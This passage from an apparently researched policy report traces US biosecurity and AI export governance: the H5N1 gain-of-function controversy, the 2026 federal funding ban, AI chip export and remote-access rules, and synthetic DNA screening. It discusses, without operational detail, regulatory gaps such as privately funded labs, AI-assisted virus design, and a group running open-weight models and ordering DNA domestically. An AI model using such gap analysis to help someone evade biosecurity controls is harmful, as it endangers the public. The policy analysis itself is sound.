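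The largest effect was on cost. After the laws, each paper took roughly two to five times as much US research money. Some of that money went on guards, locks, record-keeping and training, but it is less clear how much of the increase the laws caused. Congress greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters, and a surge of grants tends to pay for buildings and researchers new to the field before it produces many papers. *Klebsiella* research had no such surge, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the extra money. The study is good evidence against the fear that regulation would end research in the field, but weaker evidence about how much regulation raised costs. No comparable study shows how many thefts or attacks the rules prevented.

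### From Asilomar to the H5N1 experiments

Funding conditions began with a voluntary halt. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger.

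NIH turned that principle into its Guidelines in 1976. NIH (2026) describes them as a term and condition of award. An institution that accepts an award must have a biosafety committee to review the work and must report serious accidents. If it receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research, all its research of that kind must follow the Guidelines, including projects funded by private companies. Many companies that take no NIH money comply by choice, and local law can require them to. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city.

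The Guidelines cover artificially altered or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory can study many dangerous natural viruses without coming under them. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would apply to natural human pathogens, toxins and other biohazards as well. Compliance would remain a condition of funding, and every four years NIH would have to approve each institution's written promise to comply. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October.

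The Asilomar scientists had worried mostly about accidents. In late 2011 two teams funded by the NIH announced results that raised the prospect of misuse as well. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had achieved something similar with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu strain. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Because ferrets catch flu much as people do, the experiments suggested that a few mutations might let it spread among people.

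Both teams were doing what scientists now call gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. They said that knowing the mutations would help health officials spot a dangerous strain in birds and prepare vaccines. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind after seeing revised versions. Fouchier also needed a Dutch export licence to send his paper to the journal *Science*. Both papers appeared in mid-2012. Flu researchers meanwhile voluntarily stopped similar experiments. They resumed them in early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

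The US government issued its first policy on such work in March 2012. Officials would review federally funded research that could make a listed agent more lethal or transmissible, and if lesser precautions were not enough, they could classify the work or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) described further funding requirements for research on H5N1 and 14 other agents. Some advocates of tougher oversight thought these requirements too weak. A September 2014 policy made universities responsible for identifying the risks. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, it also covered 15 pathogens and required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions to possible dangers.

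### The pause and the reviews, 2014–2025

In October 2014, three months after the CDC and smallpox accidents, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked scientists with other funding to pause such experiments voluntarily.

By then researchers were publicly disputing how likely this work was to cause a pandemic. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated that a laboratory working for one year on a virulent, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting one. They multiplied this by the number of deaths a pandemic might cause, which gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier recalculated the risk using the safeguards in his own building and estimated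 that such accidents would happen billions of years apart.

Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on infections among staff at other high-security laboratories, while Fouchier assumed that his special precautions would work almost perfectly together. The 2014 accidents are evidence against his approach, since well-equipped federal laboratories had misjudged their own safety. The accidents do not establish Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate either, because a pandemic requires much more than one worker's infection. But even the lower end of their estimate, an expected 2,000 deaths a year, is a large risk to accept for an uncertain contribution to vaccines.

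The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review framework. Officials would review a proposal before funding it if they could reasonably expect the work to create an enhanced version of a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. They would ask whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Klotz and Koblentz, who studied biological risks for an arms control group, called the principles reasonable but thought the review process needed strengthening.

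Only a handful of projects reached that review. NIH staff had to refer them, and they judged that research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH partly funded, did not qualify. That decision became a political issue after Covid. The experiments that became public involved viruses too distantly related to the Covid virus to have produced it, but they raised the question of who should decide what counts as risky. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) named the Wuhan work and the pandemic as reasons for the next policy, which the Biden administration released in May 2024.

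The 2024 policy combined the dual-use and pandemic reviews and applied them to many more agents. It also put more weight on threats to crops and animals (Zimmer and Mueller 2024) and reserved the highest scrutiny for work such as reviving extinct pathogens. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters believed that earlier restrictions could not ensure safety. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy placed substantial new burdens on researchers and review committees. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but told Zimmer and Mueller he was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about risky projects.

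The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace it. The order also ended federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in other foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. NIH carried out those instructions in June, and a notice quoted by the University of Maine shows that they covered collaborations in which no money changed hands.

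The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations to protest that the agency had suspended dozens of grants, some for work long regarded as essential to public health. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but others quoted by *Science* thought its wording was so broad that it might stop fairly safe experiments with large benefits.

### The 2026 ban

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came more than a year later and is dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. It also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern.

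Research is banned if it meets two conditions. First, it must be intended to produce one of seven outcomes, actually produce one, or carry a substantial risk of doing so. These outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which hosts it can infect, and reviving an extinct agent. Second, the research must be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example through an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The definition can cover newly discovered viruses because it has no list of named pathogens. It also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

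Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets the definition or could do so. If it could, a panel at the university helps assess its risks and benefits and plan how to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous. A single national review body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers answered no. If an approved project unexpectedly produces something that may meet the definition, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

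An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) warns that this exposes institutions to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for money.

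The hardest term in the policy to interpret is "substantial". The policy forbids experiments with a substantial risk of a listed outcome but allows those where experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" to go ahead after review, and it defines neither phrase with a number. Virologists often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test drugs. This changes the hosts the virus infects, which is a listed outcome, so whether the work is banned depends on whether a panel thinks it could cause serious harm to society. In most cases the panel should conclude that it could not, but a university that risks losing all its life sciences grants may drop the experiment rather than submit it for review.

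ASM (2026) argued that the broad categories would hinder the country's response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the government should spend on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought officials meant to discourage infectious disease research generally.

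Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, defended the breadth of the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He argued that no number of lists could anticipate everything biologists might make. He is right about lists, as the SARS example shows. But a researcher can check a list and be sure of the answer, whereas a definition based on risk depends on the judgment of whoever applies it, and the first person to apply it is a researcher who wants the grant. Lipsitch told Reardon that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

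Much therefore depends on the agencies' guidance. The policy sets two different deadlines for issuing it, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (mid-January 2027) in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until NIH sets its own requirements.

### Work that no federal grant pays for

The ban applies to federal money, and the rules weaken as the connection to that money becomes more distant.

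| Who pays and where | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| A federal agency, anywhere | No dangerous gain-of-function research; national review of work that might become it |
| A private funder, at an institution that takes federal life sciences money | The institution must identify the work and report it to its main federal funder every year |
| A private funder, at a company or laboratory that takes none | Nothing binding, though ignoring the policy may affect future eligibility for funding |

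Work done purely on a computer is mostly outside the ban too, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A scientist may use an AI model to design a more dangerous virus, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. The White House has promised to set up a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

A funding condition binds only those who accept the money, so stopping all such research would require further legislation. The policy acknowledges this in a footnote and leaves the options to a working group. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the group's work as yet to come.

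Congress already regulates possession of select agents regardless of who funds the work. It could require a licence for specified kinds of experiment in the same way, and private laboratories would then face inspection and prosecution. Defining those experiments would be harder in criminal law, because courts can strike down a statute too vague for people to know what it forbids. A grant officer can resolve a doubtful case by asking for changes to the experiment, but under a criminal statute a scientist must be able to tell before starting work whether the experiment needs a licence. Without such a law, a company like the one in Reedley, with no federal grants to lose, can largely ignore the ban unless it handles a listed agent.

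## Export controls from encryption to AI chips, 1993–2026

US export controls apply however a company is funded, but only when an item or the knowledge behind it goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. A US company that takes no federal grants can largely ignore the 2026 ban on dangerous virus research, for example, but it still needs a licence to sell an advanced DNA synthesizer to a laboratory in China. Since 2022 the most prominent US controls have been those meant to keep powerful AI chips from Chinese companies.

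### How US export control works

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over dual-use exports. The previous law had expired in 2001, and presidents had since kept the controls going by renewing a declaration of national emergency. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone who wilfully breaks them can go to prison for up to 20 years.

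An exporter first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List. Nvidia's H100, a processor for training and running AI models, falls under an entry for advanced chips. The entry gives the reasons for control, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for those reasons. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which reviews the application with other departments. The bureau applies a presumption of denial to some exports and reviews others on their merits, case by case.

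A product that isn't on the list may still need a licence because of its use or its buyer. A company can ship an ordinary pump to most countries without a licence, unless it knows the pump is going to a biological weapons plant. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organizations, and exporters need a licence to sell them goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one.

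US export rules can apply to goods that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over a foreign-made chip if the manufacturer used certain US technology, software or equipment.

Showing someone a document can also count as an export. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, called a deemed export. The employer may need a licence before the colleague can join the project. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents.

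BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. It sent letters to Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips in August 2022, six weeks before it published a general rule. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and commitments it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision three months later. In June 2026 Commerce sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops AI models.

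The 2018 Act lets BIS act this quickly by exempting it from the usual duties to consult the public and from most judicial review. A company can still argue in court that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, but it generally cannot ask a judge whether the bureau had good reasons for its decision.

The regulations do not cover most technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, or research that scientists intend to publish. A US virologist therefore needs no export licence to publish a method for making a flu virus more contagious, and a company needs none to post a model's weights online for anyone to download. The restricted-data rule in nuclear law is nearly the opposite, since it can make a private person's own deductions secret. For many years, the exclusion for freely available software did not apply to encryption software.

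### Encryption code as speech

In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written Snuffle, a program that turned a common, unrestricted mathematical function into an encryption method covered by the export rules. In 1993 officials told him he would need a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995.

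The government treated paper and computer files differently. In 1994, officials told an engineer named Philip Karn that he could freely export a textbook with encryption programs printed in the back. They then refused to let him export a floppy disk containing the same programs. President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department in 1996, but Commerce kept the distinction.

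A federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text a programmer writes, to explain ideas to one another precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They held that code was no less expressive for being something a computer could run. They therefore treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, like the injunction against *The Progressive*. They struck it down because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought national security required it, had no firm deadline for deciding, and faced no review by a court. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way of operating a machine.

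The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before that panel ruled, so the 1999 opinion does not bind any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his computer law course. In April 2000 another federal appeals court agreed with him that source code is protected speech, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But the judges also held that how far the government may regulate code depends partly on what the code does. The government would have to show that the danger was real and that its rule restricted no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

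By then Commerce had largely given way. From January 2000 people could publish encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Neither case reached the Supreme Court.

Bernstein's reasoning would be less helpful to someone publishing an AI model's weights. Programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but few people would read billions of numerical weights as an explanation. Junger's test leaves more room for regulation. In 2001 a third appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did. A narrow ban on publishing demonstrably dangerous weights might therefore survive, although the government would need much better evidence of danger than it had for encryption.

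### The licence for Fouchier's paper

European Union law also exempts published information and basic research from export control, but the Dutch government interpreted those exemptions narrowly in 2012. It told Ron Fouchier that sending his paper on airborne H5N1 flu to the American journal *Science* would be an export of controlled technology. Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest in April and received it within days. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the requirement in court.

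In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. It held that the exemption for basic research did not apply because finding out how to make the virus spread through the air was a practical goal, and that the exemption for public information did not apply because the method was new. On that reasoning, the public information exemption would cover a paper only after someone else had published its contents.

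In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set aside the ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence. Yoshihiro Kawaoka had published similar experiments from Wisconsin without an export licence. The Dutch government had the power to stop Fouchier's paper but approved it almost at once, so the episode shows more about how far the law could reach than about how well it prevents misuse.

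### Pathogens and laboratory equipment

Most biological export controls apply to physical things. Their common source is the Australia Group, an informal association that began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imports from Western companies. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. They agree on lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and each member enforces them through its own licensing law. If one member refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

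The Australia Group's equipment lists include fermenters for growing bacteria in bulk and machines that can assemble long stretches of DNA. Breweries and vaccine makers also use fermenters, so most applicants have ordinary reasons for wanting the equipment. The group has no treaty or inspectors, and China, which makes its own DNA synthesizers, is not a member.

In January 2025 the United States went further on its own, when BIS began requiring licences to send certain countries, including China, advanced flow cytometers, which sort and measure individual cells, and some mass spectrometers for studying proteins. Hospitals use some of these machines to study cancer, but the bureau was concerned that the machines also produce the large, detailed datasets needed to train AI models for biological design. Unlike the Australia Group's lists, which are meant to stop weapons programmes, the 2025 rule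 was also meant to slow a rival's biotechnology.

### Chip rules, 2022–2025

BIS published its first general controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rules required a licence to export to China any chip that exceeded a limit on processing power and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Fast links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. BIS also restricted the machines used to make advanced chips.

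Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them.

The October 2023 rules replaced the test based on links with one based on processing power, so the H800 now needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said these rules reinforced the 2022 controls on chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing power. In December 2024 BIS added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said that round of controls was meant to delay China's development of advanced AI.

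In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy chips fairly freely. About 120 other countries faced limits, generally around 50,000 H100s each through 2027, though trusted buyers could qualify for more. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the strictest controls.

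The Diffusion Rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level that few if any models had then reached. Weights that anyone could download were exempt. The control would have made it legally harder for a company to copy its best model to a poorly guarded foreign data centre, where it could be stolen.

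In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and US allies over the rule's effects. BIS did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removed the entry for model weights and the related rule on weights produced abroad.

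### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25%. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. A US laboratory had to test the chips, and a maker's shipments of a given chip to China could not exceed half the volume it had sold to customers in the United States.

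Export licence applications are normally confidential, but the 2018 Act lets Congress obtain them and, in some circumstances, publish them. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published applications for AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved.

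The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are now on the Pentagon's list of firms it believes have ties to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks.

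Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) point out in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it has stopped them. Beijing had also discouraged its companies from buying the chips. The records are therefore good evidence of how freely Washington was prepared to sell, but poor evidence of how much computing power China gained.

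### Rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent time on them in Malaysia. The October 2023 rules required a licence to send chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they left unclear whether this covered selling the chips' computing power over the internet. BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology.

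BIS released an interim rule against this practice on 16 November 2026. An interim rule binds companies while the agency is still taking comments, and this one took effect three days after its release. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

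That amount is 12 million points of total processing performance, which BIS calculates for each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 points per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek said that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At that rate, 760 H100s could do the same training in about five months. The threshold is low enough to cover the training of a strong model from 2024, though the newest models take far more computing. It also looks strict compared with the H200 licences, since BIS had approved the outright sale of roughly a hundred times as many chips to Alibaba.

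The rule still applies after chips are delivered. If a Malaysian data centre that has been serving local banks starts renting the same machines to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence once the rented computing power exceeds the threshold. Computing power at separate sites is added together if the sites share their work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping.

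Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The exception is when the recipient is a US company or its subsidiary and the supplier files reports.

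BIS may not have the power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit authority over access to controlled items through cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A court might ask why the bureau needed the bill if it already had the power.

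BIS argues that changing what a chip is used for counts as a transfer within the foreign country. This is reasonable when a data centre switches to Chinese customers, because the regulations already defined a transfer to include a change in end use. BIS also claims that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023, and it has invited companies to report their own violations. That claim is weaker, because the bureau's published advice had led companies to think the rentals were legal.

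### The Megaspeed listing

In 2024, US authorities began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had diverted chips to China. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

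The US Commerce Department blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed after a scandal over a former executive. In late October, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the spying accusation groundless, and Megaspeed said it complied with US export rules. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025.

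McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect, because BIS had left out a designation that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. McGuire's objection is therefore too strong for the best chips, though it may hold for weaker ones. The listing also came 17 months after Nvidia had decided not to supply the company.

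### Chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members often attach bills to it that might not pass alone. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the fiscal year 2027 version, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The final text was still unpublished, and Congress had not passed it.

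The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell series, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe an updated draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. The bill also addresses remote access, so passing it could settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority. The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor their location. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and direct US officials to press allies to do the same.

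In 2025 Nvidia helped get a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called location tracking untested and perhaps infeasible, but Nvidia has now announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although the software may not stop determined smugglers even if it works for cooperative customers.

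### Smuggling, computing power and the Chinese lag

Estimates of AI chip smuggling depend on indirect evidence. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used public reports and other evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* examined sales contracts and company filings and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

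Even at the central estimate, the leak would be serious compared with China's own production. A Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. But the leak would still be far smaller than what Chinese companies wanted to buy, judging by the later applications for 3.4 million chips.

The best public count of large AI computing clusters is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. In their data on 500 systems, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so China's true share may be higher. The researchers also counted machines by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese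 companies rent abroad.

Model capability is a more direct measure of what the controls were meant to affect. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single capability score and uses it to measure how long Chinese developers take to match each US advance. It found an average lag of 7 months between 2023 and 2025, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

It is hard to say how much of that lag the controls caused. US companies led before 2022 and had more money and experience. Chinese developers could also legally buy the H800 for about seven months in 2023 and the H20 for longer, so many models in the comparison were trained on hardware that the rules allowed. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, and he had little reason to overstate the effect of US policy. The controls have probably left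 Chinese companies with much less computing power than they would have bought, but the effect on their best models is less certain and may have been a delay of only a few months.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure that gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but his argument could still be right in the long run. China had been subsidizing its chip industry for years before 2022, so the controls did not create its ambition to make its own chips, though they gave Chinese AI companies a stronger reason to buy from local suppliers.

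### Delay and catastrophic risk

Slowing China's AI industry does not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions the danger that advanced models could aid spying, cyberattacks, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction. But whether the new rule applies depends on where a customer's parent company is based, so a careful Chinese hospital network could need a licence for computing power that a reckless American company could rent without one.

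Supporters of the controls believe that delay reduces the risk. If fewer companies can train the most capable models, governments have fewer companies to watch and thieves have fewer to steal from. A lead also gives US developers time to slow down and test a dangerous model without being overtaken. This argument depends on how they use that time. If US companies use a seven-month lead over China only to race one another, the most dangerous models could arrive just as soon.

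The controls could also slow China without reducing the danger, because most of the leading models come from US companies. No rule about shipping chips to Asia would cover an accident or a stolen model in California. Conversely, the Australia Group's lists may keep equipment from a weapons programme while doing little to slow any country's economy, and a control on sending closed weights abroad could reduce theft without denying chips to legitimate buyers.

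Critics of the chip controls expect smuggling, better software and Chinese chips to erode the delay the controls impose on Chinese AI development. They also argue that treating AI as a contest makes the US and Chinese governments less willing to share warnings or agree on limits, and that a Chinese developer short of chips may cut safety testing before it cuts training. There is little direct evidence on either effect. Rough measurements support the claim that the controls cause delay, but the claim that delay makes the world safer still rests mostly on predictions about how companies and governments will behave.

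The controls are weakest against small groups. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but running one may take only a few. Once a developer has published the weights, a terrorist group could run the model on a few rented machines, far below the 760-chip threshold. The group would still need DNA to turn the model's advice into a virus, but it could try to order that from a domestic company without exporting anything.

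## Screening rules for synthetic DNA, 2010–2026

A biologist who wants a particular gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which builds the molecule from chemicals and ships it. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus this way, without starting from a sample of the virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA companies' current screening to that experiment.

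DNA synthesis companies are well placed to screen orders because they see the sequence and know who is paying before they make the DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA makers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and having one. Screening also puts little burden on others, since a biologist with an ordinary order may never notice the check and AI developers do not have to do anything.

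### How a company checks an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene 1,500 bases (chemical letters of DNA) long from a DNA synthesis company. The company's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It usually finds nothing worrying, and the company makes the gene. If part of the order resembles a sequence of concern, a specialist reviews the match. The match may be a routine gene that a dangerous bacterium shares with harmless relatives.

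The company also confirms the customer's identity and checks the name against government lists of banned buyers. For a flagged order, it asks about the customer's institution and the planned use. A new customer with no laboratory would have to explain much more than a virologist at a vaccine institute, who may have a good reason to want a gene from a dangerous virus. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, concedes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that decisions about such orders can be subjective.

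The company then fills or refuses the order and keeps a record either way. It may also report the order to the authorities. If an outbreak later turns out to involve engineered DNA, investigators can search those records for the buyer, so someone who gets past the screening software still risks being identified.

Software does most of the screening cheaply, but the specialists who review flagged orders are expensive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening them stays roughly fixed. If a specialist spent three hours on a flagged order at $80 an hour, the $240 would be a minor expense on a $10,000 order but more than the price of a $100 one.

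### Voluntary guidance, 2009–2023

In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the US government issue screening guidelines, according to a report by the research institute JCVI. In 2009, before the government had issued any, leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

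The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft in November 2009 and the final *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) the next October. The guidance asked companies to verify customers and to look for sequences unique to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US laboratories must register to hold. Some scientists objected that other microbes could be dangerous too. HHS replied that too little was known about those microbes to say which sequences should concern a company, according to a news item reposted by Pandemic Information News (2010). The same item reported that the rules were voluntary and that foreign companies made much of the world's custom DNA.

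Some specialists preferred voluntary rules. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change as technology changes. That is true, but HHS also took 13 years to replace the voluntary guidance.

The replacement guidance, issued in October 2023, was voluntary and applied to more kinds of genetic material and to more people. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the HHS office responsible for the guidance, says that customers, DNA makers and resellers should verify that anyone receiving a sequence of concern has a legitimate use for it, and should record the transfer. The guidance also recommends that companies making benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA, check their customers and identify sequences of concern before a machine makes them.

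### A funding condition, 2024–2026

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed agencies to make research grants conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* reported that most DNA companies already screened orders voluntarily, so the new condition mattered mainly for the rest. The White House science office published its screening framework on 29 April 2024. The framework would require scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers from suppliers that declared they followed the screening rules.

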